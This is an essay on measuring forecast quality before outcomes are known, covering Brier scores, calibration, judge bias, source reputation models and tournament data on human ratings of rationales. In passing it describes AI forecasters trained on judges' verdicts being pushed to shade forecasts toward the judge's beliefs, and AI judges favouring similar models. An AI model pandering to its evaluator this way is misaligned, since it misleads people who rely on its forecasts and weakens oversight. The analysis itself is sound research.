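# Measuring forecasting quality when human judges cannot verify the forecasts they assess

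## What makes a forecast good, and what a judge can see before the outcome

Judgmental forecasting means putting probabilities on future events, such as a change of government by December. Researchers measure the quality of these forecasts by waiting for the outcome and comparing the two. People who use forecasts often have to decide how far to trust a probability before the outcome is known, so they read the reasoning behind it, compare it with a rival forecast, or notice whether it has changed their mind. A person who assesses a forecast at this stage is a judge, and a language model that does so is an AI judge. How well these judgments track accuracy is an empirical question, and much of the evidence on it concerns human forecasters.

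In July 2026, while writing Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander had to assess a forecast whose outcome was years away. Some Silicon Valley philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold, and Alexander wanted to know its chances. He asked an AI forecaster built by the start-up FutureSearch how likely it was that US respiratory infections would halve by 2040. It answered 7%, with 212 sources and a rationale (the written explanation that accompanies a forecast). The forecast took five minutes and cost $8. Checking it against the outcome would have meant waiting until 2040, so he asked two other forecasters. A competing system from the start-up Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts) gave 5 to 10%, depending on how one read an ambiguity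 in the wording. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but all three forecasters could have relied on the same literature and repeated its mistakes.

### Scoring a forecast against its outcome

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, described more than half a century of controversy among weather forecasters over how to verify forecasts, and attributed much of it to the difficulty of agreeing on a scale of goodness. The score now named after Brier is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability of an event and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast that is certain and wrong scores 1, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

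FutureSearch gives a 7% chance that infections will halve by 2040, and a hypothetical optimist gives 40%. If infections do not halve, FutureSearch scores 0.07² = 0.0049 and the optimist scores 0.40² = 0.16, so FutureSearch wins because lower scores are better. If they do halve, FutureSearch scores 0.93² = 0.8649 and the optimist scores 0.60² = 0.36, so the optimist wins by a wide margin.

Which forecast was better before anyone knew? Suppose the true chance of the event is q. The score that a forecast of p can expect is then

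q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term on the right is luck, which no forecaster can remove. The second is the squared distance between the forecast and the true chance, and it is zero only when p equals q. Forecasters therefore get their best expected score by reporting their honest probability, and statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. If the true chance is 7%, the expected score is about 0.065 for FutureSearch and 0.174 for the optimist, though the optimist still has a 7% chance of getting the better score.

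A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. In the summer of 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, within the year. That forecast is now on a list of failures, but some experts defend the forecasters by pointing out that events good forecasters put at 5% should happen one time in twenty. This defence weakens as more forecasts miss in the same direction. It never fails completely, though, because surprises about AI progress tend to be correlated, so a run of them may amount to one large error.

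Accuracy can be measured for a single forecast, as its score, or for a forecaster, as the average score over many forecasts. Skill shows only in the average, and often only after a great many questions. Even the results of a whole tournament depend heavily on luck. For example, Preseen's AI finished third in the spring 2026 season of the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, but its entry was fortieth partway through the summer season.

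Calibration is a property of a forecaster rather than of a single forecast. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a probability near 10% happen about 10% of the time, those given 70% happen about 70% of the time, and so on. This is different from being right. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a conclave of 100 cardinals, where forecasters estimate each cardinal's chance of becoming pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, since one in a hundred succeeds, but the forecast doesn't help distinguish one cardinal from another. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to each of the rest. One of the five front-runners succeeds, which is 20% rather than 10%, so this forecaster's calibration is much worse even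 though the forecast is more useful. The Brier score correctly ranks the second forecaster higher, with an average of about 0.0085 against 0.0099 for the first.

Brier scores depend on the difficulty of the questions, which makes them hard to compare. A forecaster who knows only how often a given kind of event occurs, and always gives that rate, can expect a score of 0.25 on coin-flip questions and 0.0475 on events with a 5% chance. Alexander similarly points out that the claim that a system "gets 85% of questions right" is uninformative unless one knows whether the questions were about elections or about the sun rising tomorrow. (Counting right answers is also not a proper rule, since forecasts of 51% and 99% earn the same credit.) Forecasters should therefore be compared on the same questions, but even then the mix of questions can affect who scores better. In an example from Paleka and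 colleagues, half the questions are coin flips and half concern rare events. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the coin flips averages about 0.125. One with no insight into the rare events and a modest edge on the coin flips gets a better score, about 0.1.

All these measures require the outcome, y. A proper scoring rule can encourage honesty years before the event, but only if the forecaster expects someone to score the forecast later. For the common cold, such scoring is doubtful even in 2040. One obstacle in FutureSearch's rationale was that the United States has no routine surveillance of colds across the population, so a halving would be hard to verify even if it occurred.

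Studies that compare judges' assessments with accuracy usually report a correlation coefficient, r, which ranges from −1 to 1. At 1, the two quantities rise together along a straight line; at −1, one falls along a straight line as the other rises; at 0, there is no straight-line relation between them. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one quantity that such a line accounts for, so an r of 0.3 accounts for 9%. Lower Brier scores are better, so ratings that track accuracy well correlate negatively with them.

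### Rating, preference and persuasion

Before the outcome is known, a judge can often see the forecast probability, the reasoning behind it and how far other forecasters differ. For example, Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares probabilities from three AI companies with those of experts and the Metaculus forecasting community, and includes the AI systems' reasoning. Sometimes a judge can also see the forecaster's record on earlier questions whose outcomes are now known, though this is only indirect evidence about the forecast being judged.

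The rationale for the 7% forecast illustrates how much a judge can check before the outcome. According to the rationale, several requirements must all be met at once. More than 200 viruses cause colds, and fifty years of vaccine work have failed. The project's own roadmap puts commercial products at least five to seven years away, and few people are likely to keep using a nasal spray regularly to prevent a mild illness. A judge could confirm each of these claims, look for missing obstacles, and notice if two requirements overlap. These checks would not show whether the obstacles justify a forecast of 7% rather than 2% or 20%.

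Researchers collect three kinds of verdict from judges who cannot see the outcome, including ratings and preferences. A rating is a score for the quality or usefulness of one forecast or rationale. Without an outcome to compare it with, the judge has to rely on their own idea of what good forecasting looks like. A preference is a choice of the better of two forecasts or forecasters. The judge doesn't have to settle on a scale, but must pick a winner even when both forecasts are poor, and almost no one can judge odds finely enough to choose between 7% and 8.8%.

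Persuasion can be measured without asking the judge to evaluate the forecast. The judge states a probability before and after reading it, and the measure is how far the probability moved. This is close to what many buyers of forecasts care about. AI forecasters can set out their reasoning explicitly, which Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* calls useful for persuading decision-makers to take the forecasts seriously.

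The three can diverge in a single reader. Alexander also asked both systems about a US-China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres, a cause that his own movement was funding heavily. FutureSearch returned 1% and Preseen 2.2%. The same two systems had impressed him on the common cold. This time he admitted to an "uh oh" moment, then set the numbers aside, reasoning that these systems probably aren't good at such questions. He may well be right, but he had no way to check, and he acknowledged that he had rejected the AI forecasters the first time they really challenged his worldview.

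### Why the judge cannot check

Three separate obstacles stand between a judge and the truth about a forecast, and they call for different remedies.

One is time, since the answer about colds is fourteen years away. People already ask about much later dates. Hanania, in *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*, describes trying out a new Metaculus tool by asking for the chance that AI will kill 80% of humanity by 2100. Contest organisers avoid the problem by choosing questions that will be settled soon. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* (2026) calls for questions with an objective answer by the end of 2027 and a source that settles it. Some questions never get an answer, such as what a policy caused, as opposed to what followed it.

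Researchers who want scores immediately use backtests, which restrict a system to what people knew at some past date and ask it about events since. But knowledge of the future leaks in. Paleka and colleagues imagine a question from 2021 on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A system with access to the scoring date, 2025, can deduce that the answer is "no", because a "yes" could not be settled before 2026, when she would have turned 100.

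Another obstacle is that the judge may lack knowledge that other people have. Most readers cannot tell whether the rationale's account of rhinoviruses is sound, but a virologist can, and a patient layman with 212 sources could partly check it. A better-informed judge would overcome this obstacle.

The last obstacle has no such fix. A judge's foresight is their own ability to predict the outcome, and the system being assessed may have more of it. Manheim's *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* uses chess to explain the problem. In 1970, grandmasters could have ranked chess programs correctly by grading their moves, because the grandmasters played better than any program. By the late 1990s, the moves grandmasters favoured were not always the ones that won, and a decade later their grades would have been worthless. They would have marked down strong moves they did not understand. Chess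 programs can still be ranked by playing them against each other. Forecasts can similarly be scored against outcomes, but for long-range questions the outcome isn't known for years. Until then, a forecast that is better than the judge's own can look just like a mistake.

### Where AI forecasters stand

Whether that last obstacle is real depends on how good the systems are, and they have improved quickly. In September 2026 AI systems took first and second place in the Metaculus Cup, the first time an AI had won, AFP reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Hindustan Times reported that humans came third and fourth, that another AI system came fifth, and that one man in Texas built the winner in less than 150 hours of work. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters. This is the latest completed cup, since the next season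 closes on 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026).

A stricter comparison is between ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus chose for their records, and the ten bots that did best on a qualifying set of questions. The bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts, so they cannot copy them. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported that the professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question. Metaculus explains that, on a question that resolves "yes", the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bot team's probability to the professionals'. A lead of 0.26 means that the professionals gave what happened a probability about 0.26% higher, in relative terms, than the bots did. In the second quarter of 2025 their lead was 20 points, or about 22%. The summer gap is a statistical tie, because if the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce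 a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still scored higher than every bot, down from nine in the spring.

Results from ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasters, are similar but more disputed. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and used extrapolation to cover the time since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026), from a company that sells superforecasters' work, objected that the baseline was frozen and that those superforecasters had worked largely alone, with little updating. It also questioned whether the systems were forecasting or mostly repackaging market prices. These are fair complaints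 about ForecastBench, but they don't undermine the Metaculus results, which used fresh human forecasts from professionals who could see and discuss each other's work.

On questions that resolve within months, then, the best AI systems predict about as well as the best human forecasters. Most judges are less skilled than that, and an official reading a briefing or a volunteer in an experiment would probably predict less accurately than the system they are assessing. An evaluator can therefore no longer assume that the judge is the better forecaster. Nobody knows how AI systems and people compare over longer spans, because the cup covers only four months and competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough to be scored over years. A judge who thinks 7% is too low for 2040 may be right, but has no more of a track record at that distance than the system does.

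## Why a judge's verdict depends on the judge's own beliefs

Before the outcome is known, a judge who wants to reward accuracy can try to estimate which forecast will score best. That requires a probability for the event, and the judge has only their own. So even an honest, careful and open-minded judge who understands the Brier score will tend to favour forecasts close to what they already believe. This follows from the scoring formula and applies to AI judges as well as people.

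### The nearer forecast wins

Let p be the forecast and t the best probability anyone could give on the available evidence. From here on, q is the judge's own probability. As before, the true expected Brier score of the forecast is

(p − t)² + t(1 − t),

but the judge doesn't know t, and so expects

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) is the same for every forecast of the same event, so of two forecasts, the judge expects the one closer to q to score better.

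Suppose the best available probability is 10%, but the judge thinks it is 40%. Forecaster A gives 10% and forecaster B gives 30%. A's true expected score is 0.09 and B's is 0.13, where lower is better. But the judge expects A to score 0.30² + 0.24 = 0.33, where 0.30 is the judge's own error, and B to score 0.10² + 0.24 = 0.25, so the judge picks B.

A judge can be quite inaccurate and still choose the better forecast. The judge's expected score for A minus that for B is (A − B)(A + B − 2q), which changes sign when q passes the midpoint of the two forecasts, here 20%. The judge chooses correctly whenever q and t are on the same side of that midpoint, so a judge who thought the chance was 1% or 19% would correctly choose A. But the task gets harder as forecasters improve, because two good forecasts and their midpoint are all close to t. For the 7% and 8.8% forecasts about respiratory infections,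 the judge's belief would have to be on the correct side of 7.9%. Choosing wrongly between those two would make little difference to the score on one question, but the best systems now differ by small margins.

Changing the scoring rule doesn't remove the problem. Every strictly proper rule (one where no other report does as well as the honest one) has a switching point somewhere between the two forecasts, and the judge's belief determines which of them wins. For A and B, a logarithmic score would move that point from the Brier score's 20% to about 19%. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* that the Brier score is the only strictly proper rule whose expected penalty, for a given true chance, depends only on the forecast's distance from it. Other rules can rank imperfect forecasts differently. If the true chance is 70%, the Brier score favours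 a forecast of 79% over one of 60%, while a logarithmic score very slightly favours 60%.

The derivation treats the judge's probability, q, as fixed, but sensible people update when they learn that a good forecaster disagrees with them. If the judge moves halfway towards the average of the two forecasts, from 40% to 30%, the judge still chooses B. When the judge respects A and B equally, no amount of deference can change the choice, because moving towards the average never takes the judge past it. To choose A, the judge needs some reason to trust A more than B, such as a better record on resolved questions or something in A's rationale.

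### What persuasion adds

A rationale can change q. Suppose A's rationale describes obstacles the judge had not considered, and the judge's probability falls from 40% to 15%. The judge now expects a score of 0.13 from A and 0.15 from B, and so prefers A. The judge prefers A only when q is below 20%, so a fall to 21% would have left B ahead. Moving q from 40% to 20% takes fairly strong evidence. By Bayes' rule, the correct way to revise a probability given new evidence, the judge has to think the evidence about 2.7 times as likely to exist if the event is not going to happen as if it is.

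This account of the judge's change of mind does not involve t, the best available probability. If t had been 30%, B would have been the better forecaster, with an expected score of 0.21 against A's 0.25. The same rationale could still have moved the judge from 40% to 15%, and A would have won. The judge would then have moved from 10 points away from t to 15 points away.

| Probability used | Chance of the event | Expected score of A (10%) | Expected score of B (30%) | Better forecast |
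|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge before reading | 40% | 0.33 | 0.25 | B |
| Judge after A's rationale | 15% | 0.13 | 0.15 | A |
| Best available, if t is 10% | 10% | 0.09 | 0.13 | A |
| Best available, if t is 30% | 30% | 0.25 | 0.21 | B |

An experimenter who records only the judge's probabilities sees the same change in them whether the true probability is 10% or 30%. Persuasion is therefore evidence of accuracy only if accurate forecasters are more persuasive than inaccurate ones, which is a question for experiments. Forecasters judged by persuasion also get no credit for confirming a correct belief, because a perfect forecast of 40% may not move a judge who already thinks 40%.

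### Judging the source by its agreement

A judge who reads several forecasts from one source also forms an opinion of the source. The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro modelled this for news outlets in *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006). In their model, readers don't know how good an outlet is, and infer that it is better when its reports match what they already expected. This inference follows from Bayes' rule, because good sources are right more often and a report that fits a reader's expectations is, as far as the reader can tell, more likely to be right.

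A small example shows the size of the effect. It uses a model from the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, which Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, describe. A good source always reports the truth, and a bad one in effect flips a coin. Suppose the judge considers each kind equally likely and is 80% sure that the answer to some question is "yes". The source reports "no". A good source would do this only if the answer were "no", which the judge thinks has a 20% chance, while a bad source would do it half the time. The judge's probability that the source is good becomes

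(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.29.

If the source had reported "yes", the probability that it is good would have risen to 62%. If the judge then learns that the answer was "no", the probability that the source is good becomes 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or 67%, because a good source was certain to report "no" and a bad one had an even chance of doing so. The same report lowered this probability by almost half before the outcome was known and raised it above its starting value afterwards.

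The judge's belief in "yes" falls from 80% to 57%. The judge now has a lower opinion of the source but has still moved a long way towards its answer. This result would count as a failure in a study that collected ratings and as a success in a study of persuasion.

Without feedback, repeated disagreement lowers the judge's trust in a source further, even if the source is right. Suppose the source contradicts the judge on three unrelated questions, and the judge is 80% sure of the opposite answer each time. Without learning the answers, the judge lowers the probability that the source is good to 6%. If the judge learns that all three reports were correct, that probability rises to 89%.

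If things the judge is 80% sure of come true 80% of the time, a source that contradicts them is usually wrong, so it is usually reasonable for the judge to lower the source's reputation. The judge makes mistakes when the source knows something the judge does not, and those cases are the main reason to consult a forecaster. Scott Alexander's rejection of both AI systems' forecasts about a US-China treaty follows this pattern.

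Having two forecasting systems should still help the judge somewhat. In the example, if a second source independently reports "no", the judge's belief in "yes" falls further, to 31%, and trust in the first source recovers from 29% to 46%. This result depends heavily on the two reports being independent, which may not be true of two AI forecasters that share sources or underlying models.

The example is crude because real sources are neither perfect nor useless, and forecasters give probabilities instead of "yes" or "no". Relaxing these assumptions changes the numbers more than the pattern. If a good source is right 90% of the time, a "no" lowers the judge's trust in the source to 34%, a "yes" raises it to 60%, and a "no" that proves correct raises it to 64%.

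People do seem to reason in roughly this way, at least about simple claims. Collins and colleagues asked 131 people to rate the reliability of sources from 0 to 10, then to rate them again after reading a claim from each. In one item, a clinical nurse specialist recommended either plenty of fluids or Valium for a severe cough. Expected claims raised the ratings by an average of 0.45 points, and unexpected ones lowered them by 1.12. In a repeat of the experiment with 79 people on an online work platform, expected claims again raised ratings, by 0.51 points, but unexpected claims lowered them by only 0.2 points, which could have been due to chance. None of these claims was a forecast, so the experiments support the mechanism but don't show how strongly it affects people who judge probabilities.

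In companion experiments, when a source seemed unreliable, such as a drug addict giving medical advice, people became less convinced of the claim than they had been before they heard who made it. They were treating the source as worse than a coin flip, which the coin-flip model does not allow. A forecaster with a poor reputation might therefore push a judge away from a correct probability.

### Why feedback matters

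Gentzkow and Shapiro mainly studied how news outlets respond to this. An outlet that wants a reputation for quality has a reason to slant its reports towards what its readers already believe, even when its own information supports a different conclusion. This incentive is weaker when readers are likely to learn the truth from another source, because they may then discover that a slanted report was wrong.

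The Brier score gives a simple version of the same trade-off. Suppose a forecaster believes t and knows that the judge believes q. With probability f, someone will score the forecast against the outcome; otherwise the forecaster gets whatever score the judge expects. The forecaster then does best by reporting

p = ft + (1 − f)q.

Suppose the forecaster's probability t is 10% and the judge's probability q is 40%. A forecaster who is certain to be scored against the actual outcome should report 10%. One with an even chance of this should report 25%, and one who will never be scored against the outcome should report the judge's 40%. This assumes that the forecaster knows what the judge thinks and cares only about the score. Many human forecasters care about other things, but developers who train AI systems on judges' verdicts give those systems an incentive to maximize the score.

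### When a judge's verdict carries information

Judges can still be useful even though their verdicts depend on their own beliefs. In *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024) find that people who never learn the truth about anything can, under the right conditions, still discover exactly how accurate each source is.

In one model, a person faces a long series of questions. On each one, the person reasons about the answer alone and then sees a source's report. Let a be the correlation between the person's reasoning and the truth, and α the correlation between the source's reports and the truth. If the person's errors are unrelated to the source's errors, the correlation between the reasoning and the reports is a × α. With enough questions, a person who knows a can divide by it to recover α, even if their own judgement is weak. For example, if a is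 0.2 and α is 0.9, the person will see a correlation of only 0.18 with the source, but 0.18 / 0.2 = 0.9.

The difficulty comes when the judge and the source lean the same way. Let b measure how strongly the judge's reasoning leans in some direction, such as towards one political party, and β how strongly the source's reports do. The judge believes their own reasoning has no lean, and comes to trust the source at

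α + bβ / a.

Since a is in the denominator, a weak judge magnifies a small shared bias. Suppose a judge has an accuracy of 0.2 and a bias of only 0.1. An unbiased source with an accuracy of 0.6 earns trust of 0.6, equal to its accuracy. A source with an accuracy of 0.3 but a strong bias of 0.7 in the judge's direction earns 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.65, so the judge prefers it. If the judge's accuracy were 0.5, the biased source would earn only 0.44 and the judge would choose correctly. A weak judge magnifies the bias because it expects to agree only slightly even with a perfect source, and so takes slight agreement as strong evidence of quality.

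Gentzkow and colleagues had politics in mind, but a judge could share other leanings with a forecaster, such as optimism about new technology or a habit of expecting things to stay as they are. Their result assumes that the judge sees very many questions, that biases stay constant, and that the judge is certain their own reasoning is neutral. They show that the result still holds if the judge allows that their reasoning may be slightly biased. But a judge who trusts no source, including their own reasoning, can never learn which sources are good.

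AI judges may be especially likely to share errors with the systems they assess, since developers train many models on similar data with similar methods. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports an experiment in which AI judges marked other models' answers to hard exam questions without seeing the correct answers. Every AI judge tended to give higher marks to models that resembled it. There is little reason to expect the problem to be milder for forecasts, because a judge might already know the answer to an exam question but not to a forecasting question.

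Averaging over many judges reduces the random errors in their beliefs, but not the systematic errors they share. Witkowski and colleagues prove that scoring forecasts against a stand-in for the outcome, under a Brier-type rule, gives the right ranking in expectation if and only if the stand-in is correct on average. Judges' beliefs can serve as the stand-in. Suppose that t is again 10%, and that half the judges think it is 0% and half think it is 20%. Every judge is wrong, but their errors cancel out. The average penalty is 0.01 for A and 0.05 for B, and the difference of 0.04 equals the true difference between the forecasts. If half the judges instead think 30% and half think 50%, the average penalty is 0.10 for A and 0.02 for B. B then wins however many judges take part, because their beliefs are 30 points too high on average.

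If each judge independently has a 60% chance of picking the better forecast, a majority vote of 25 judges will be right about 85% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 about 98% of the time. This is the jury theorem of the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. But if each judge has only a 40% chance, the panel of 101 will be right about 2% of the time. Agreement among a large panel is therefore reassuring only if there is separate reason to think its members do better than chance on that kind of question.

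Judges' errors are a particular concern when an event is unlikely, because they may not average out. If the best available probability is 2%, a judge who is off by ten percentage points must be too high, since a probability can't be below zero. For the judges' average to be correct, many slight underestimates would have to offset a few large overestimates. That can happen, but there is no obvious reason to expect it. Many of the long-range questions people most want answered are about events that are probably unlikely.

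A rationale can help even a single judge with poor foresight, because checking a step is often easier than predicting the event. For example, A might reach 10% by multiplying the chances of three requirements: 50%, 50% and 40%. A judge who notices that the two 50% requirements are the same can see that the answer should have been 20%, without any view about the event. Confirming a fact in the rationale also gives the judge information about the event that doesn't depend on trusting A.

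A judge who checks a rationale this way is much better at finding errors in it than at finding what its writer left out. The judge could confirm every obstacle that A lists and still estimate 15% when the best available probability is 30%, because A omitted the reasons to expect success.

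## Human ratings of forecasts compared with accuracy in tournaments

Forecasting tournaments let researchers check judges' ratings against outcomes. Many people answer the same questions and explain their answers, other people rate the explanations, and the outcomes are usually known within a year. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of this kind so far, using two large collections of rated explanations. All the forecasters and judges were people.

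Ratings contained information about accuracy, but they were a better guide to which forecasters were accurate than to which individual forecasts were. In the first collection, the correlation between a forecast's average rating and its accuracy was only 0.07, so ratings accounted for about 0.5% of the variation in accuracy.

### How the first tournament measured accuracy

The first collection comes from Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), a geopolitical forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. One question was whether six-party talks with North Korea would resume before 1 January 2014. With twelve days left, one forecaster gave this a 2% chance, explaining in 33 words that time was running out, that the United States still wanted to discuss nuclear weapons, and that Kim had shown no willingness to do so. The median rationale in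 the tournament's main sample was 35 words long.

The talks did not resume, so the forecast's Brier score was an excellent 0.0004. But by late December most people following the story would have scored about as well. Karvetski and colleagues therefore compared each forecast with the recent crowd, meaning the median of the previous 11 forecasts on that question, each from a different person. If the crowd's median is m, the forecast is p and the outcome is y, the forecast's accuracy is

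(m − y)² − (p − y)².

Each forecast's score is the crowd's Brier score minus the forecaster's, so higher is better and zero means a tie with the crowd. In the tournament's main sample of 55,463 forecasts, 43% beat the crowd, 9% tied and 48% did worse.

This measure removes much of the effect of question difficulty but not the effect of luck. Suppose the crowd says 30%, a forecaster says 10%, and the true chance is 10%. The forecaster scores 0.08 if the event doesn't happen and -0.32 if it does. The average score is 0.04, which is small compared with the difference between the two possible scores. A judge who correctly rated this forecast above the crowd's would still look wrong one time in ten.

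Karvetski and colleagues scored each forecaster over a whole season. On each question, they averaged the person's Brier score over every day the question was open, using the other participants' median score for days before the person's first forecast. They then calculated how many standard deviations better or worse than average the person did on that question, and averaged the results over the season, with higher again being better. This measure rewards people who update their forecasts as news arrives, whereas the measure for single forecasts uses only the first forecast that a person explained.

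### The judges and their instructions

Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, describe how the organisers collected the ratings in the tournament's fourth season. The judges were forecasters from a separate part of the tournament who were not competing with the writers of the rationales. They had learned a checklist of good forecasting practice called CHAMPS KNOW, which includes looking up how often similar events have happened and allowing for rare surprises. They rated each rationale from 1 to 5 for how useful it was and how well it applied the checklist.

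The judges knew the subject because they had already forecast the same questions. They saw each writer's rationale but not the writer's name or probability, so they were rating an argument rather than a forecast. In the North Korean example, a judge would have seen three reasons to doubt that talks would resume, without knowing whether the writer had concluded 2% or 20%. Hiding the number makes it harder for judges to favour forecasts near their own, though a rationale usually shows which way its writer leans.

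Karvetski and colleagues kept only rationales that were at least ten words long, addressed yes-or-no questions, and had at least three ratings. This left 5,190 rationales on 87 questions, with 58,104 ratings in total, or about 11 per rationale.

### A benchmark for the judges

A correlation of 0.07 might reflect poor judgement by the raters, or it might be the best anyone could do by reading rationales. Telling which requires comparing the human ratings with another method of reading the rationales.

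Researchers have been looking for signs of accuracy in forecasters' writing for about a decade. *Assessing Objective Recommendation Quality through Political Forecasting* (Schwartz, Rouhizadeh and colleagues, 2017) used words and grammar to predict which rationales would help their readers. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) compared the best and worst forecasters on a public forecasting site. The best wrote about 50% more per forecast, expressed more uncertainty and talked more about the past, and a program given only the text could tell the two groups apart about 70% of the time. *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues) found that better forecasters made more comparisons with similar past events and weighed conflicting considerations more. These methods mostly counted words,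 and they are poor at predicting the accuracy of single forecasts. When Karvetski and Huang's team combined 122 such features with word count, the score correlated with accuracy at 0.06 for forecasts and 0.39 for forecasters.

Their replacement is a set of sixty Explanation Quality Markers, patterns of reasoning described in ordinary language. One marker is using past data or base rates, and another is reducing a complex situation to a simple story. For almost every marker, the researchers wrote down in advance whether they expected it to accompany better or worse forecasts. A language model, GPT-4o, then scored every marker in each rationale as 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present).

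The researchers graded forecasts with a statistical formula and did not ask GPT-4o to judge how good they were. They fitted the formula to 28,542 rationales from the first three seasons, giving more weight to markers that had accompanied accurate forecasts, and then applied it to the fourth season.

Across the same 5,190 forecasts, the judges' ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.07 and the markers at 0.23. Both were compared with the same outcomes, so luck in the outcomes can't explain why the judges did worse. The forecasts contained information about accuracy that the judges' ratings didn't reflect.

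The comparison is somewhat unfair to the judges, however. The formula's weights were fitted to thousands of past outcomes, while nobody adjusted the judges' ratings in this way. GPT-4o was also given the probability, which the judges did not see. They therefore could not assess whether the forecast matched its rationale, one of the most heavily weighted markers in the tournament as a whole. GPT-4o's training data runs to October 2023, so it may have included the outcomes of events in 2014 and 2015, which could have affected its scores. Karvetski and colleagues preregistered their main test of the markers but added the comparison with human ratings later, as an exploratory analysis.

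The gap between ratings and markers was narrower for forecasters. Among the 141 people with at least ten rated rationales, average ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.40 and the markers at 0.50. This gap could fairly easily be chance (p = 0.097). Among the 242 people with at least five rated rationales, the correlations were 0.36 and 0.48, and chance was a less likely explanation (p = 0.028).

If ratings and accuracy both followed bell curves, which is only roughly true, a correlation of 0.07 would mean that the better-rated of two random forecasts was more accurate about 52% of the time. At a correlation of 0.40, the better-rated of two forecasters would be more accurate about 63% of the time.

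### Why averages correlate more strongly

Most of the rise from 0.07 to 0.40 probably comes from averaging, which cancels out much of the luck in single scores but not the forecaster's skill. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) describes that skill as a stable trait, which makes such averages informative. The rise doesn't mean that judges become more perceptive when they assess people.

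Suppose a share R of the variation in single scores comes from stable differences between people. In an average of k scores, the share is

kR / (1 + (k − 1)R).

Now take some invented numbers. Skill accounts for 3% of the variation in the accuracy of single forecasts. Stable differences in how well people write, as judges see it, account for 40% of the variation in ratings. Across people, skill and writing correlate at 0.6. The correlation between ratings and accuracy is then 0.6 times the square root of the product of the two shares:

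| Forecasts averaged per person | Share of accuracy due to skill | Share of ratings due to writing | Correlation between ratings and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 40% | 0.07 |
| 10 | 24% | 87% | 0.27 |
| 25 | 44% | 94% | 0.38 |
| 50 | 61% | 97% | 0.46 |

In this example, the judges cannot tell which of a person's forecasts are better. They can only weakly detect who writes like a good forecaster, but that is enough to produce a forecaster-level correlation of 0.38 after 25 forecasts. Ratings can therefore correlate fairly well with accuracy across forecasters and still be useless for choosing between two forecasts by the same person.

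Past accuracy shows the same effect. In another analysis by Karvetski and colleagues, people's accuracy in one season correlated at 0.70 with their accuracy in the next, but at only 0.13 with the accuracy of their single forecasts. By that standard, 0.07 is low but not unreasonably so. Still, someone assessing a single forecast about 2040 is in the situation shown in the first row of the table.

The difference between the two accuracy measures could also make the judges' ratings match accuracy more closely at the forecaster level. Forecasters can improve their season average by updating, and those who write careful rationales may also keep their forecasts current.

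### What the judges rewarded

The judges mostly preferred rationales with features associated with accurate forecasts. They gave higher ratings to concrete, factual rationales and to those that considered how much time was left, and lower ratings to vague, one-sided or intuitive ones. However, they misjudged how much weight to give each feature.

Length showed the clearest gap between ratings and accuracy. Ratings correlated at 0.62 with the length of the rationale (measured as the square root of its word count), but length had almost no correlation with the forecast's accuracy (−0.03). Judges also gave too much credit to factual content, which correlated with ratings at 0.64. Forecasts with more factual content did tend to be more accurate, but it added little once the other markers were taken into account.

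The extreme confidence marker picks up rationales that state flatly that something will or won't happen. When Karvetski and colleagues used all the markers and rationale length together to predict accuracy, extreme confidence had the largest weight, and it was negative. When they predicted ratings in the same way, its weight was close to zero. Across all the features, the weights that best predicted ratings were almost uncorrelated with those that best predicted accuracy (r = 0.06).

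This apparent indifference to overconfidence may come partly from the design. The judges could not see the probabilities that GPT-4o saw, such as a forecast of 99%, so they had to detect overconfidence from the wording alone. Confidence is also not always a fault. In the tournament as a whole, calling an outcome inevitable or impossible had a positive weight, perhaps because many questions were about events that were very unlikely to happen by the deadline.

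In the main tournament sample, the length of a rationale was unrelated to the accuracy of the single forecast it accompanied, but people who wrote more on average were somewhat more accurate over a season (r = 0.24). Long rationales seem to be a sign of a diligent forecaster, and judges may have been treating them as evidence that the individual forecast was good.

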